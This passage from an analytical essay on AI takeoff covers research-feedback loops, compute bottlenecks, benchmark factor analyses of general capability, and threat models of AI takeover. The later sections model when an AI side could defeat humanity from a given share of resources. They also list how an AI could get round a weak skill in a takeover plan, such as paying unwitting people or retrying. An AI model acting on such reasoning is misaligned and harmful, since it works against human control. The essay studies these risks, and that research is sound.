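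This is weak evidence for either answer. It consists of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

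The two versions differ on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and final models by the same proportion. But AI might get better at using small tests to predict results in large models. Researchers can already do this in some cases, and Chan and colleagues think nobody has enough data to tell how much these predictions will improve.

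In an intermediate case, a shortage of chips could make extra researchers less valuable but never useless. Ho and Whitfill calculate that computing power's two-thirds weight would then divide every estimate of r by three. The central estimates would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models would fall from 3.21 to 1.07. Whether AI can set off an explosion through software alone therefore depends at least as much on computing power as on how hard new ideas are to find.

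A bottleneck can also leave room for a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives an example where ρ is −0.2. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, but at that rate a decade of progress would take four months.

Training time also limits how quickly AI can build smarter AI. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so an AI that designed its successor in an afternoon might still have to wait months to use it. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a model they have already trained. Some software improvements also help mainly in very large models. If most are like this, better algorithms will stop raising capability once the available chips can't support models large enough to benefit from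 them.

### How far the loop has already closed

The standard model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate from past data that each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

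Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's publicly released Claude models gained 16 points. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overestimated the gain, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

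But the effect per point is probably rising, which an average doesn't show. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the figure for the last four would be 19 percent, above the threshold. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop has not been self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but it provides little evidence about whether the loop is self-sustaining now.

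Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work to double the overall pace. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about five times. Anthropic's own estimate was about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, in which labor counts for one-third, doubling research effort would take eight times as much labor. Anthropic's estimate implies that its engineers can become several times faster without much effect on the next model. If METR's guess is right, a fourfold gain would already have more than doubled the pace, which is one reason to doubt that the gain was really fourfold.

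Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks AI's share of the company's research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. By these ratings, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

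A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is fast even if the ratings are generous, as they may be when a company's own model assigns them. But the figure measures how much of the research AI does, not how much AI speeds research up, and the two can differ because the tasks left to people can hold up the rest. The figure also isn't evidence about r, since AI could do all the research and still find each improvement harder than the last.

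The loop could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly improves at making AI software more efficient and at other work that computers can easily check, but improves slowly at everything else. AI might also speed up only some parts of AI research, and those parts may have limited room to improve. If software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, for example, research can at most double that efficiency. AI could then produce a burst of progress that stops when the easy gains run out.

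### Christiano and Hanson

Two people could agree that r is above 1 and still disagree about takeoff, because r describes what happens after AI takes over the research. Christiano's main claim is about the years before that. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is only fairly good at it. The weaker system would already be valuable, so companies would use it and the economy would grow faster. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would change the world very quickly.

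The growth model is compatible with this view because, even with r above 1, the curve rises smoothly and the first doublings take the longest. Anthropic's figures also fit Christiano's expectation that AI will do part of the research before it does all of it.

The economic part of the prediction has less support so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies have good reason to automate their own research first, because the work happens on computers and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give them an advantage over their rivals. The loop could therefore start before AI has transformed much else. Christiano can be right about the order of events only if the rest of the economy adopts AI quickly or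 the last parts of AI research are hard to automate.

If Christiano is right, AI should be earning trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so each tenfold increase in AI revenue is some evidence for gradual takeoff. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can reply that today's systems will level off and a different kind of AI will start the explosion, so the revenue of today's systems would be little evidence about when or how it happens. This reply is consistent, but it gets less convincing as existing systems take over more of the research.

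Hanson expects the feedback to run through the whole economy. In the 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson extended the pattern set by farming and industry and concluded that the world economy might come to double in weeks, which is faster than anything in Christiano's test. But Hanson doubts that a single project could grow this way by itself, because it uses chips, tools, data and ideas that others have produced, and its own discoveries leak out or are sold. On this view, the world could have high reinvestment returns even if any laboratory cut off from everyone else would have low ones.

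Cunningham and colleagues model such a wider loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and these make AI better still. The model adds the strengths of the loops together, and progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, progress would accelerate even though neither could sustain it alone. The economic loops are slower because chip factories take years to build.

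This helps Hanson explain how the whole economy could speed up, but it doesn't show that the gains would be widely shared. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same equations could describe the revenue of a single AI company. A company that earned the most from AI and bought the most chips could pull ahead without any breakthrough in self-improvement. This would depend on how easily rivals can raise money and copy its work, neither of which r measures.

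### Rapid progress without the loop

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if it never gets much better at improving itself, because it would make total research effort grow much faster. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Forethought estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs roughly a tenth as much computing power as the year before and the supply of chips to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as the number of AI systems.

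Forethought's conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, and training runs stop getting larger. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year after it matches human effort, because algorithms keep improving and companies keep adding chips. Over a decade, it grows ten-million-fold. Forethought estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase if research were pure thinking, and raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The conservative scenario still exceeds the higher requirement by a factor of a thousand.

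That allowance is the weakest part of the argument. A larger requirement is the right correction if extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, but not if equipment sets a ceiling that no amount of thinking can get past. Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if a lack of data held up particle physics. AI could also design much better experiments and get more out of existing data. These are good reasons to expect a large speed-up, but they give less support for the figure of a century of progress in a decade, especially if new technologies need advances in the slow fields as well as the fast ones.

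In Forethought's scenario, people have less time to respond, as in the fast takeover view, but no leader pulls far ahead. Growth comes largely from more chips and more efficient software, and several companies or countries could have both.

### Which slower views need r above 1

MIRI's scenario, in which an AI quickly outpaces everyone else by improving itself, requires more than an r barely above 1. The acceleration has to be sharp and continue for many doublings before it reaches a limit, and rivals must be unable to copy the results in time. Present evidence doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't make it the most likely outcome either. The version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't require this self-improvement loop.

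The catastrophes in the main slower risk views don't require r above 1. Christiano expects an explosion eventually, and that forecast requires either r above 1 or a strong enough economic loop. But the failure he describes comes from giving important work to systems with the wrong targets, which could happen at any value of r. A disaster caused by Drexler's many separate AI services could also happen at any value of r. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to match humans across much of the economy, and ordinary research with a growing supply of chips could achieve that even if each improvement were harder than the last. In all three cases, r above 1 would mainly shorten the time people have to notice and correct the problem.

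Critch's scenario, in which several systems become superintelligent within months, needs strong reinvestment returns to explain its speed. It also needs capabilities to spread quickly enough that no project pulls far ahead of the rest. More generally, a high r is a problem for arguments about competing systems. These arguments depend on rivals staying close enough to put pressure on each other, and the higher r is, the faster rivals must copy the leader to keep up.

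## General competence that carries over between tasks

An AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming good at much else. In the fast takeover view the gains also have to spread to science, business and war, so the view requires general competence. People who call an AI "generally intelligent" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may tell us little about the others:

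- The single-algorithm claim is that one fairly simple learning method underlies all of intelligence.
- The correlation claim is that abilities rise together, so a system that beats another at one task will usually beat it at other tasks too.
- The efficient-learning claim, which uses Chollet's definition of intelligence, is that a system needs little experience to become good at an unfamiliar task.
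- The coverage claim is that a system can do nearly every task to some required standard, by whatever means.

A single algorithm does not guarantee coverage, since a newborn's brain could learn almost any job but cannot do any of them yet. Correlation can also occur without a single algorithm. For example, more money may improve a school's results in both mathematics and music, even if the two subjects have no ability in common. A company that kept a separate program for every task its customers wanted done would have coverage, even if none of the programs could learn anything new.

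### One algorithm, or one quick learner

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm. The brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. People can also learn a profession such as industrial design without being bred for it. Byrnes expects a future AI design to be similarly general, so that neither people nor other AIs would need to adapt it to each industry.

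He thinks today's language models lack this core and make up for it with vast computing power and engineering. He guesses that once someone finds the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, and that turning the algorithm from a curiosity into a superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. This takeoff would be sudden even without self-improvement, so it would hardly matter whether r, the measure of reinvestment returns, was above or below 1.

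The brain shows that one design can learn any human job, but not that the design is simple enough for a small team to find. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it. A person also takes many years to learn a profession, and most people learn only one or two. Together, people cover the world's jobs because there are eight billion of them and they specialize.

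Efficient learning is easier to test. ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of tests Chollet began, puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as finding that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The software company MindStudio points out that the model used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and that the foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

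The result makes it harder to argue that language models cannot learn quickly in new surroundings. Astra may still be an inefficient learner by Chollet's definition, which also takes prior experience into account, because before its first game it had seen vastly more text than any person has. That earlier training matters less for arguments about catastrophe, since an AI in conflict with people would already have it. The more important questions would be how much new experience the AI needed when something unexpected happened, and whether it could get that experience without anyone noticing.

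### Many services in place of one mind

Fast and slow arguments seem to make similar assumptions about how general the AI is. A 2021 comparison of seven well-known takeover scenarios sorted them by speed, by how many systems end up in control, and by how the AI's goals go wrong, but all seven involved broadly capable AI that could carry out long-term plans.

The scenarios as written involve generally competent AI, but the slower ones may not need it. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems take over police work, manufacturing and the running of companies, and they pursue measurable targets such as fewer reported crimes. The same thing could go wrong if a different, specialized system did each job. The argument assumes much more if it requires general competence in one system than if it only requires AI as a whole to cover the work.

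Comprehensive AI Services is the most detailed picture of a world where AI covers the full range of tasks without a single general mind. Drexler (2019) proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to one superintelligent agent. In this picture, AI systems provide services such as translation, engineering design and medical research. Engineers build broad systems out of narrower parts, so a self-driving car that chats with its passengers would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. When customers want something that no existing system can do, services that specialize in development build and test a new system that can. The whole collection is then generally intelligent, though no individual system needs to be.

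AI can still improve rapidly in this picture, because automated research keeps producing better tools for AI research. Drexler calls automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, although the wiki table of takeoff scenarios marked him as "No?" on whether there will be one. His account differs from MIRI's in that a whole industry gets better at making AI, rather than one system getting smarter.

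Drexler had practical reasons to expect many specialized systems instead of one general one. In 2019, AI that had learned one video game had trouble transferring its skill even to similar games, so it seemed odd to train one system to hold a witty conversation and drive a car. Language models have since undermined this argument, because one general model can now translate, summarize, converse and write code. Drexler later conceded that broad ability can be put into a single system more simply than he had thought, and that general agents may be easier to build as a result. He also pointed out that companies still adapt these models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, and he thinks the services picture describes how people organize AI quite well.

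Drexler seems to be right on both points, but together they are less reassuring than his original picture. A system that can only translate is no use for planning a coup, but a general model working as a translator has many other abilities, and only its training, its instructions and its limited access to other systems restrict it to translation.

### The dangers Drexler accepts

Drexler acknowledges that AI services could be dangerous. Criminals and hostile governments could use them, and companies could use them to make products that please people while harming them. Linked services might begin to behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to. Someone could also deliberately use the services to build a dangerous agent, perhaps one that tries to make as much money as possible. Drexler even accepts that steeply accelerating research could give one organization a decisive strategic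 advantage. A single company or state might therefore dominate even if no single AI system does.

He disputes that the world would be defenseless against a superintelligent agent. He argues that by the time anyone builds such an agent, people will have, or could easily have, equally capable AI services, which they could use to design defenses and watch for threats. This depends on people preparing in time.

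Drexler also argues that competition gives people little reason to let AI make strategic decisions. AI will take direct control in missile defense and financial trading, where speed matters, but strategy is slower. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time can pick one in seconds. Leaders can also approve in advance a plan that calls for very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force.

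This is a good argument about formal authority but a weaker one about control. A leader who picks from a list that only an AI can evaluate makes the final choice, but the AI has already made most of the decision by choosing what to put on the list. Drexler suggests using several competing advisers, which would help as long as their mistakes differ. But he admits that competition may favor systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. The argument also covers only strategic decisions. An organization makes thousands of smaller decisions for each strategic one, and together these can determine its direction.

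### Abilities that rise together

The correlation claim has the most data behind it. Researchers collect many AI models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, and look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why the scores vary. Factor analysis models what the scores have in common, while principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. If the first factor or component captures most of the variation, one number per model is enough to roughly predict its score on each test.

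Researchers have applied these methods to language models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) uses a public leaderboard from July 2026 that lists some models several times with different settings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) uses published results for models released up to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* include similar analyses.

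| Source | Sample | Method | Share captured by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79% of total variance |
| Zhu | Same sample | Factor analysis with three factors | 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% of total variance |
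| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | Its own collection of model responses | Principal components | Almost 70% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | The data behind its capability index | Principal components | About half of total variance |

According to Krakauer, the first component of a set of mental tests usually captures 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people, so language models look at least as one-dimensional as people do. The number of further factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu's rule leaves one. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a looser rule in *From Benchmarks to Skills* and found eight in a sample of 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

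These percentages are less impressive than they look, because models have got better at almost everything over time. Suppose companies improve twelve unrelated skills every year, and the variance between years is four times the variance among models of the same year. The correlation between any two skills across the whole sample is then

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

If k benchmarks all have the same correlation c with each other, the first component captures a share of

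(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 82 percent, slightly more than Zhu found. Yet in this example, a model's skill at one task doesn't predict how it compares with other models of the same year on any other skill. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73.

Zhu and Krakauer therefore removed the effect of release date. Krakauer's figure fell from 90 percent to 77 percent, whereas five unrelated skills would have given a figure closer to 20 percent. The figure from Zhu's factor analysis fell from 74.5 percent to 59.6 percent, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. Much of the correlation remains, so release date cannot fully explain it.

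What remains may still reflect companies' budgets rather than a shared ability. At any given date, the richest companies can afford more chips, more data and more training on every kind of task. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor too, but they interpreted it as general achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge, rather than general intelligence. Factor analysis can't distinguish a shared ability from the effect of budgets, because both produce the same correlations.

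Krakauer sees signs that models are becoming more specialized. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component captured 92 percent of the variance in four benchmarks. Among models released since September 2024, it captured 64 percent, but that group has only four models. Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the leftover correlations average about −0.25 if the leftovers are similar in size, whether or not the models specialize.

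Four of the twelve benchmarks Zhu analyzed imitate paid work or other multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu predicted a model's score on each of these four from its results on the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The average is therefore a good predictor of how models compare, even on tests that resemble jobs, but about a fifth of the variation remains unexplained.

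None of these methods can detect a task that every model fails, because if all the scores are zero, there is no variation to explain and the task drops out of the analysis. People who design benchmarks also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and that some current models can do and others can't. Scores on such tasks can be strongly correlated even if there are many other tasks that no AI can do.

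### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think AI will continue to have gaps like these. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and treats it as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, they conclude that no single scale can rank all intelligent systems. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. For example, an image classifier may recognize thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle.

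They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not show that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI has broad ability, because researchers have established the link between IQ and other skills only in people.

The argument about weights works when neither system is better at everything. Suppose one AI scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for negotiation, and another scores 5 for both. The first has the higher average if both skills count equally, but the second does if negotiation counts three times as much. A third AI that scores 9 for mathematics and 6 for negotiation beats both, whatever the weights. MIRI's claim that AI will surpass people in every field describes a case like this, so it requires AI to have no important weaknesses left, but it doesn't require a single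 scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will lose all its important weaknesses. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI are built differently.

The benchmark results do not refute the argument that differences in design will leave lasting gaps in competence, since a correlation among today's tests does not settle how to weight other tasks. The argument is also incomplete, because differences in design make gaps likely without making them permanent, and developers have a strong incentive to close any gap that costs money.

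Recent results show that a model's ability can be uneven across tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and computers can easily grade both kinds of task.

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how AI did on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, graded by the standards they apply to each other. There were 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models averaged 65 percent.

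In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

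The test is small and covers one employer's desk work, and the graders were judging machines that might replace them. Still, it shows that a model can meet most of a job's requirements without doing the whole job acceptably. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 82 percent, the model meets all 20 only 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent it meets them all 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore lead to a sudden improvement on the whole job. AI that fails every task in one year's test might pass most of them soon afterwards, even if the pace of research doesn't change.

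### Forty-nine tasks out of fifty

Suppose a plan for taking over the world needs 50 tasks to succeed, and an AI is superhuman at 49 of them. If the AI is about as good as a competent person at the last one, the gap may hardly matter. If it has only a one-in-ten chance there, the whole plan has at most a one-in-ten chance, however good the AI gets at the other 49. A less brilliant AI with a 98 percent chance at each of the 50 tasks would succeed 36 percent of the time.

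The philosopher Stuart Armstrong explored a similar case in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI with social, spatial and scientific ability, and defined its power as the three scores multiplied together. An AI that scores 10 on each has a power of 1,000, while one that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If the two are equally hard to build, the specialist is more dangerous. Under this formula, a score near zero greatly reduces an AI's power, but a high score in one area can make up for mediocre scores in the others. Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

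The AI in our example could also get around its weakness in several ways. It could choose a different plan. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that a general system can search through many approaches, while a narrow one can try only one. It could learn the missing skill, if it learns efficiently. If failure has no consequences, it could keep trying. With a one-in-ten chance of success each time, 22 independent attempts give it a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It could also get someone else to do the task.

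How well these workarounds serve the AI depends on the task. If it cannot lay pipes, it can pay a plumber who doesn't know what the pipes are for. But if it cannot tell when its human contacts have become suspicious, it can't easily ask another person for help without revealing the plan, and it may not get a second attempt. A weakness of this kind would also affect many other steps, so the count of 49 out of 50 would be misleading. Several of the faults seen in Epoch's test are similar, because a worker who settles for the first attempt and misses the most important facts will do so in every part of a project.

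People could try to protect themselves by finding something the AI does badly and making sure that every plan it could make depends on it. Strange intelligence makes this difficult, because we don't know in advance where the gaps are, and the next model may not have the same ones.

In the slower views, AI has no secret plan, so a task it can't do is much less of an obstacle. A company whose AI can do 49 out of 50 tasks employs a person for the last one because doing so is profitable. If each task used to need one worker, 49 of the 50 have lost their jobs, and the remaining one may have a lot of bargaining power. That worker could slow the loss of human control only by refusing to cooperate, and rival companies would meanwhile find someone willing to do the task.

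### What each argument requires

Every argument here relies on AI being competent across a range of tasks, but the arguments differ in how wide that range must be and whether a single system must cover it.

| Argument | Coverage it needs | Other claims it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's self-improving AI | Everything its plan requires, in one system | Efficient learning, probably |
| Byrnes's new kind of AI | Almost every human task, in one design | Single algorithm and efficient learning |
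| AI at the level of a human genius (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Everything its plan requires, in copies of one system | Efficient learning, probably |
| Christiano's gradual failure | Much of society's important work, across many systems | None |
| Drexler's services | Very broad for the full picture, but a misuse disaster may need only a few dangerous services | None |
| Critch's Production Web | Whole supply chains, across many systems | None |
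| Gradual disempowerment | Most of the work that gives people influence | None |

The first three arguments probably depend on efficient learning, because an AI cannot practice taking over the world. It might rehearse parts of the plan in simulations, but people would respond in ways it had not trained for. In the slower arguments, companies can collect data, retrain their systems and correct mistakes over many years, so systems that learn slowly would be enough.

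AI must handle the widest range of tasks in scenarios where people die out and it carries on without them, because nobody is left to do the tasks it can't. A permanent loss of control can happen with a narrower range, since people may continue to do those tasks.

None of the arguments strictly needs abilities to rise together. If they do, an AI that becomes excellent at research will tend to become good at strategy and persuasion too, which would make MIRI's scenario easier to believe. If they don't, an AI that is excellent at AI research could still build the abilities it lacks one by one, much as Drexler's development services would. Because skill at AI research can make up for other gaps, a gap in that skill is especially important, and current models still have a large one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good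 as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the improvement the human researchers had found.

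## Turning intelligence into power

An AI that could do every task well would still have to turn that ability into power to take over. Arguments for catastrophe rely on either a strong or a weak assumption about how much power intelligence can bring. In the strong version, a sufficiently intelligent AI could start with almost nothing, perhaps a rented server and an internet connection, and defeat everyone. In the weak version, AI that already ran much of the world's industry, weapons and communications could win a conflict with people. This requires a much weaker assumption about what intelligence can achieve, since a group of ordinary people in that position might win too.

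### What each scenario requires

A sequel to the 2021 comparison of seven takeover scenarios set out what each scenario assumes about the AI's abilities and the pressure on people to keep using AI.

| Scenario | What the AI must be able to do | Pressure to keep deploying AI |
|---|---|---|
| One AI rapidly improves itself ("brain in a box") | Defeat everyone, starting from almost nothing | Hardly matters once the AI is loose |
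| Critch's surge, with several superintelligent systems within months | Defeat everyone, starting from a strong position | Enough to get the systems released |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with one winner | Defeat people and rival AIs, starting with one project's resources | A race between projects |
| Christiano's gradual failure | Nothing, because there is no overt takeover | Steady incentives to keep deploying |
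| A later Christiano story, in which AI fakes the information people rely on | Defeat everyone, starting from a strong position | Steady incentives, with serious efforts to fix faults |
| Critch's Production Web | Defeat everyone, starting from a strong position | Strong |
| Christiano's crisis scenario | Defeat everyone after some disaster has weakened them | Strong |

Slow scenarios generally assume weaker takeover abilities than fast ones, and stronger competitive pressure. In a fast scenario, people fail to stop the AI because they have no time to respond once it is loose. In a slow one, they have years, and often some visible accidents to learn from, so there must be another reason they carry on, such as profit, military rivalry, lobbying by companies that benefit, or real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong. The AI may also already have factories, money and drones when the conflict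 starts. If people behave more carefully, the AI has to be more capable to take over.

The scenarios also differ in which abilities matter. An AI with almost no resources would have to gain control of things people own, so it would rely heavily on persuasion and hacking. An AI that already ran factories could rely on robots, drones or biotechnology.

The sequel adds a scenario in which one AI is barely ahead of its rivals but finds a single trick that society can't defend against, such as an exceptional method of manipulation. This scenario requires society to have a fatal weakness that an AI can find and exploit without general competence or a large research lead. Nobody knows whether such a weakness exists.

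Nobody knows how large an advantage a takeover requires. Economic reasoning suggests it takes a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power, because everyone else will resist. History suggests it might take less. In 1920, Adolf Hitler commanded a negligible share of the world's resources, and about twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. But he took over an existing state before he attacked any others, and a coalition with more resources then defeated him. Many people with similar ambitions failed. His rise shows that someone can gain great power starting with few resources, but it is poor evidence that greater intelligence makes this likely.

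### Two sides dividing the world's resources

A simple example clarifies the difference between the strong and weak versions. Suppose the AI side holds a share s of the world's resources other than intelligence, such as territory, factories and weapons, and people hold the remaining 1 − s. Let people's total capacity for thinking be 1 and the AI side's be I. We can then use two of the economists' formulas for combining inputs to represent each side's strength in a conflict.

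If strength is the square root of resources times intelligence, the two sides are level when

√(s × I) = √(1 − s), which gives I = (1 − s) / s

An AI side with 10 percent of the resources needs 9 times its opponent's intelligence to be evenly matched. With 1 percent it needs 99 times, and with a millionth it needs about a million times. Under this formula, the AI side can win from any starting share if its advantage in intelligence is large enough.

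The harmonic mean, 2KI / (K + I), makes it much harder for intelligence to replace other resources. As I grows without limit, the AI side's strength approaches 2s, while people's strength is 2(1 − s) / (2 − s). These are equal when s is about 38 percent, so an AI side with less than that can never match people's strength, however intelligent it is.

| AI side's share of resources | Intelligence needed, square root | Intelligence needed, harmonic mean |
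|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 9 times | No amount is enough |
| 25% | 3 times | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 45% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | Equal | Equal |

These numbers are not estimates, since nobody has measured how well intelligence replaces territory or weapons in a conflict. The 38 percent threshold also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. We set people's intelligence and the world's resources both equal to 1, so neither is especially scarce. If the world had ten times as many resources for each unit of human thinking, thinking would be the scarcer input and the threshold would fall to about 9 percent. With a tenth as many, it would rise to about 49 percent. The square-root figures would be the same either way.

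The illustration also assumes that people act together. Suppose instead that humanity is split into three rival blocs that refuse to help each other, each with 30 percent of the resources and a third of humanity's thinking. Under the square-root formula, an AI side with the other 10 percent of the resources would need to do as much thinking as all of humanity to match any one bloc, and nine times as much to match a united humanity.

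### A soft takeoff with one winner

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI drives similar progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years might be just as decisive. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and a company can keep its ideas secret more easily than a whole industrial economy can.

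The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because a military lead depends on the economy behind it. An army from 1939 would have beaten any army of 1910 at first, but it would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 could not supply. Similarly, an AI company with a large lead in software would still have to buy its chips and electricity from others.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas keep it ahead for less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to be three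 years ahead.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would keep the same lead in time, as in the growth model of self-improvement. But if the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks quickly as progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong.

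He gave up only part of the conclusion. He still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of the takeoff. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones without fighting them. A company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, might take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

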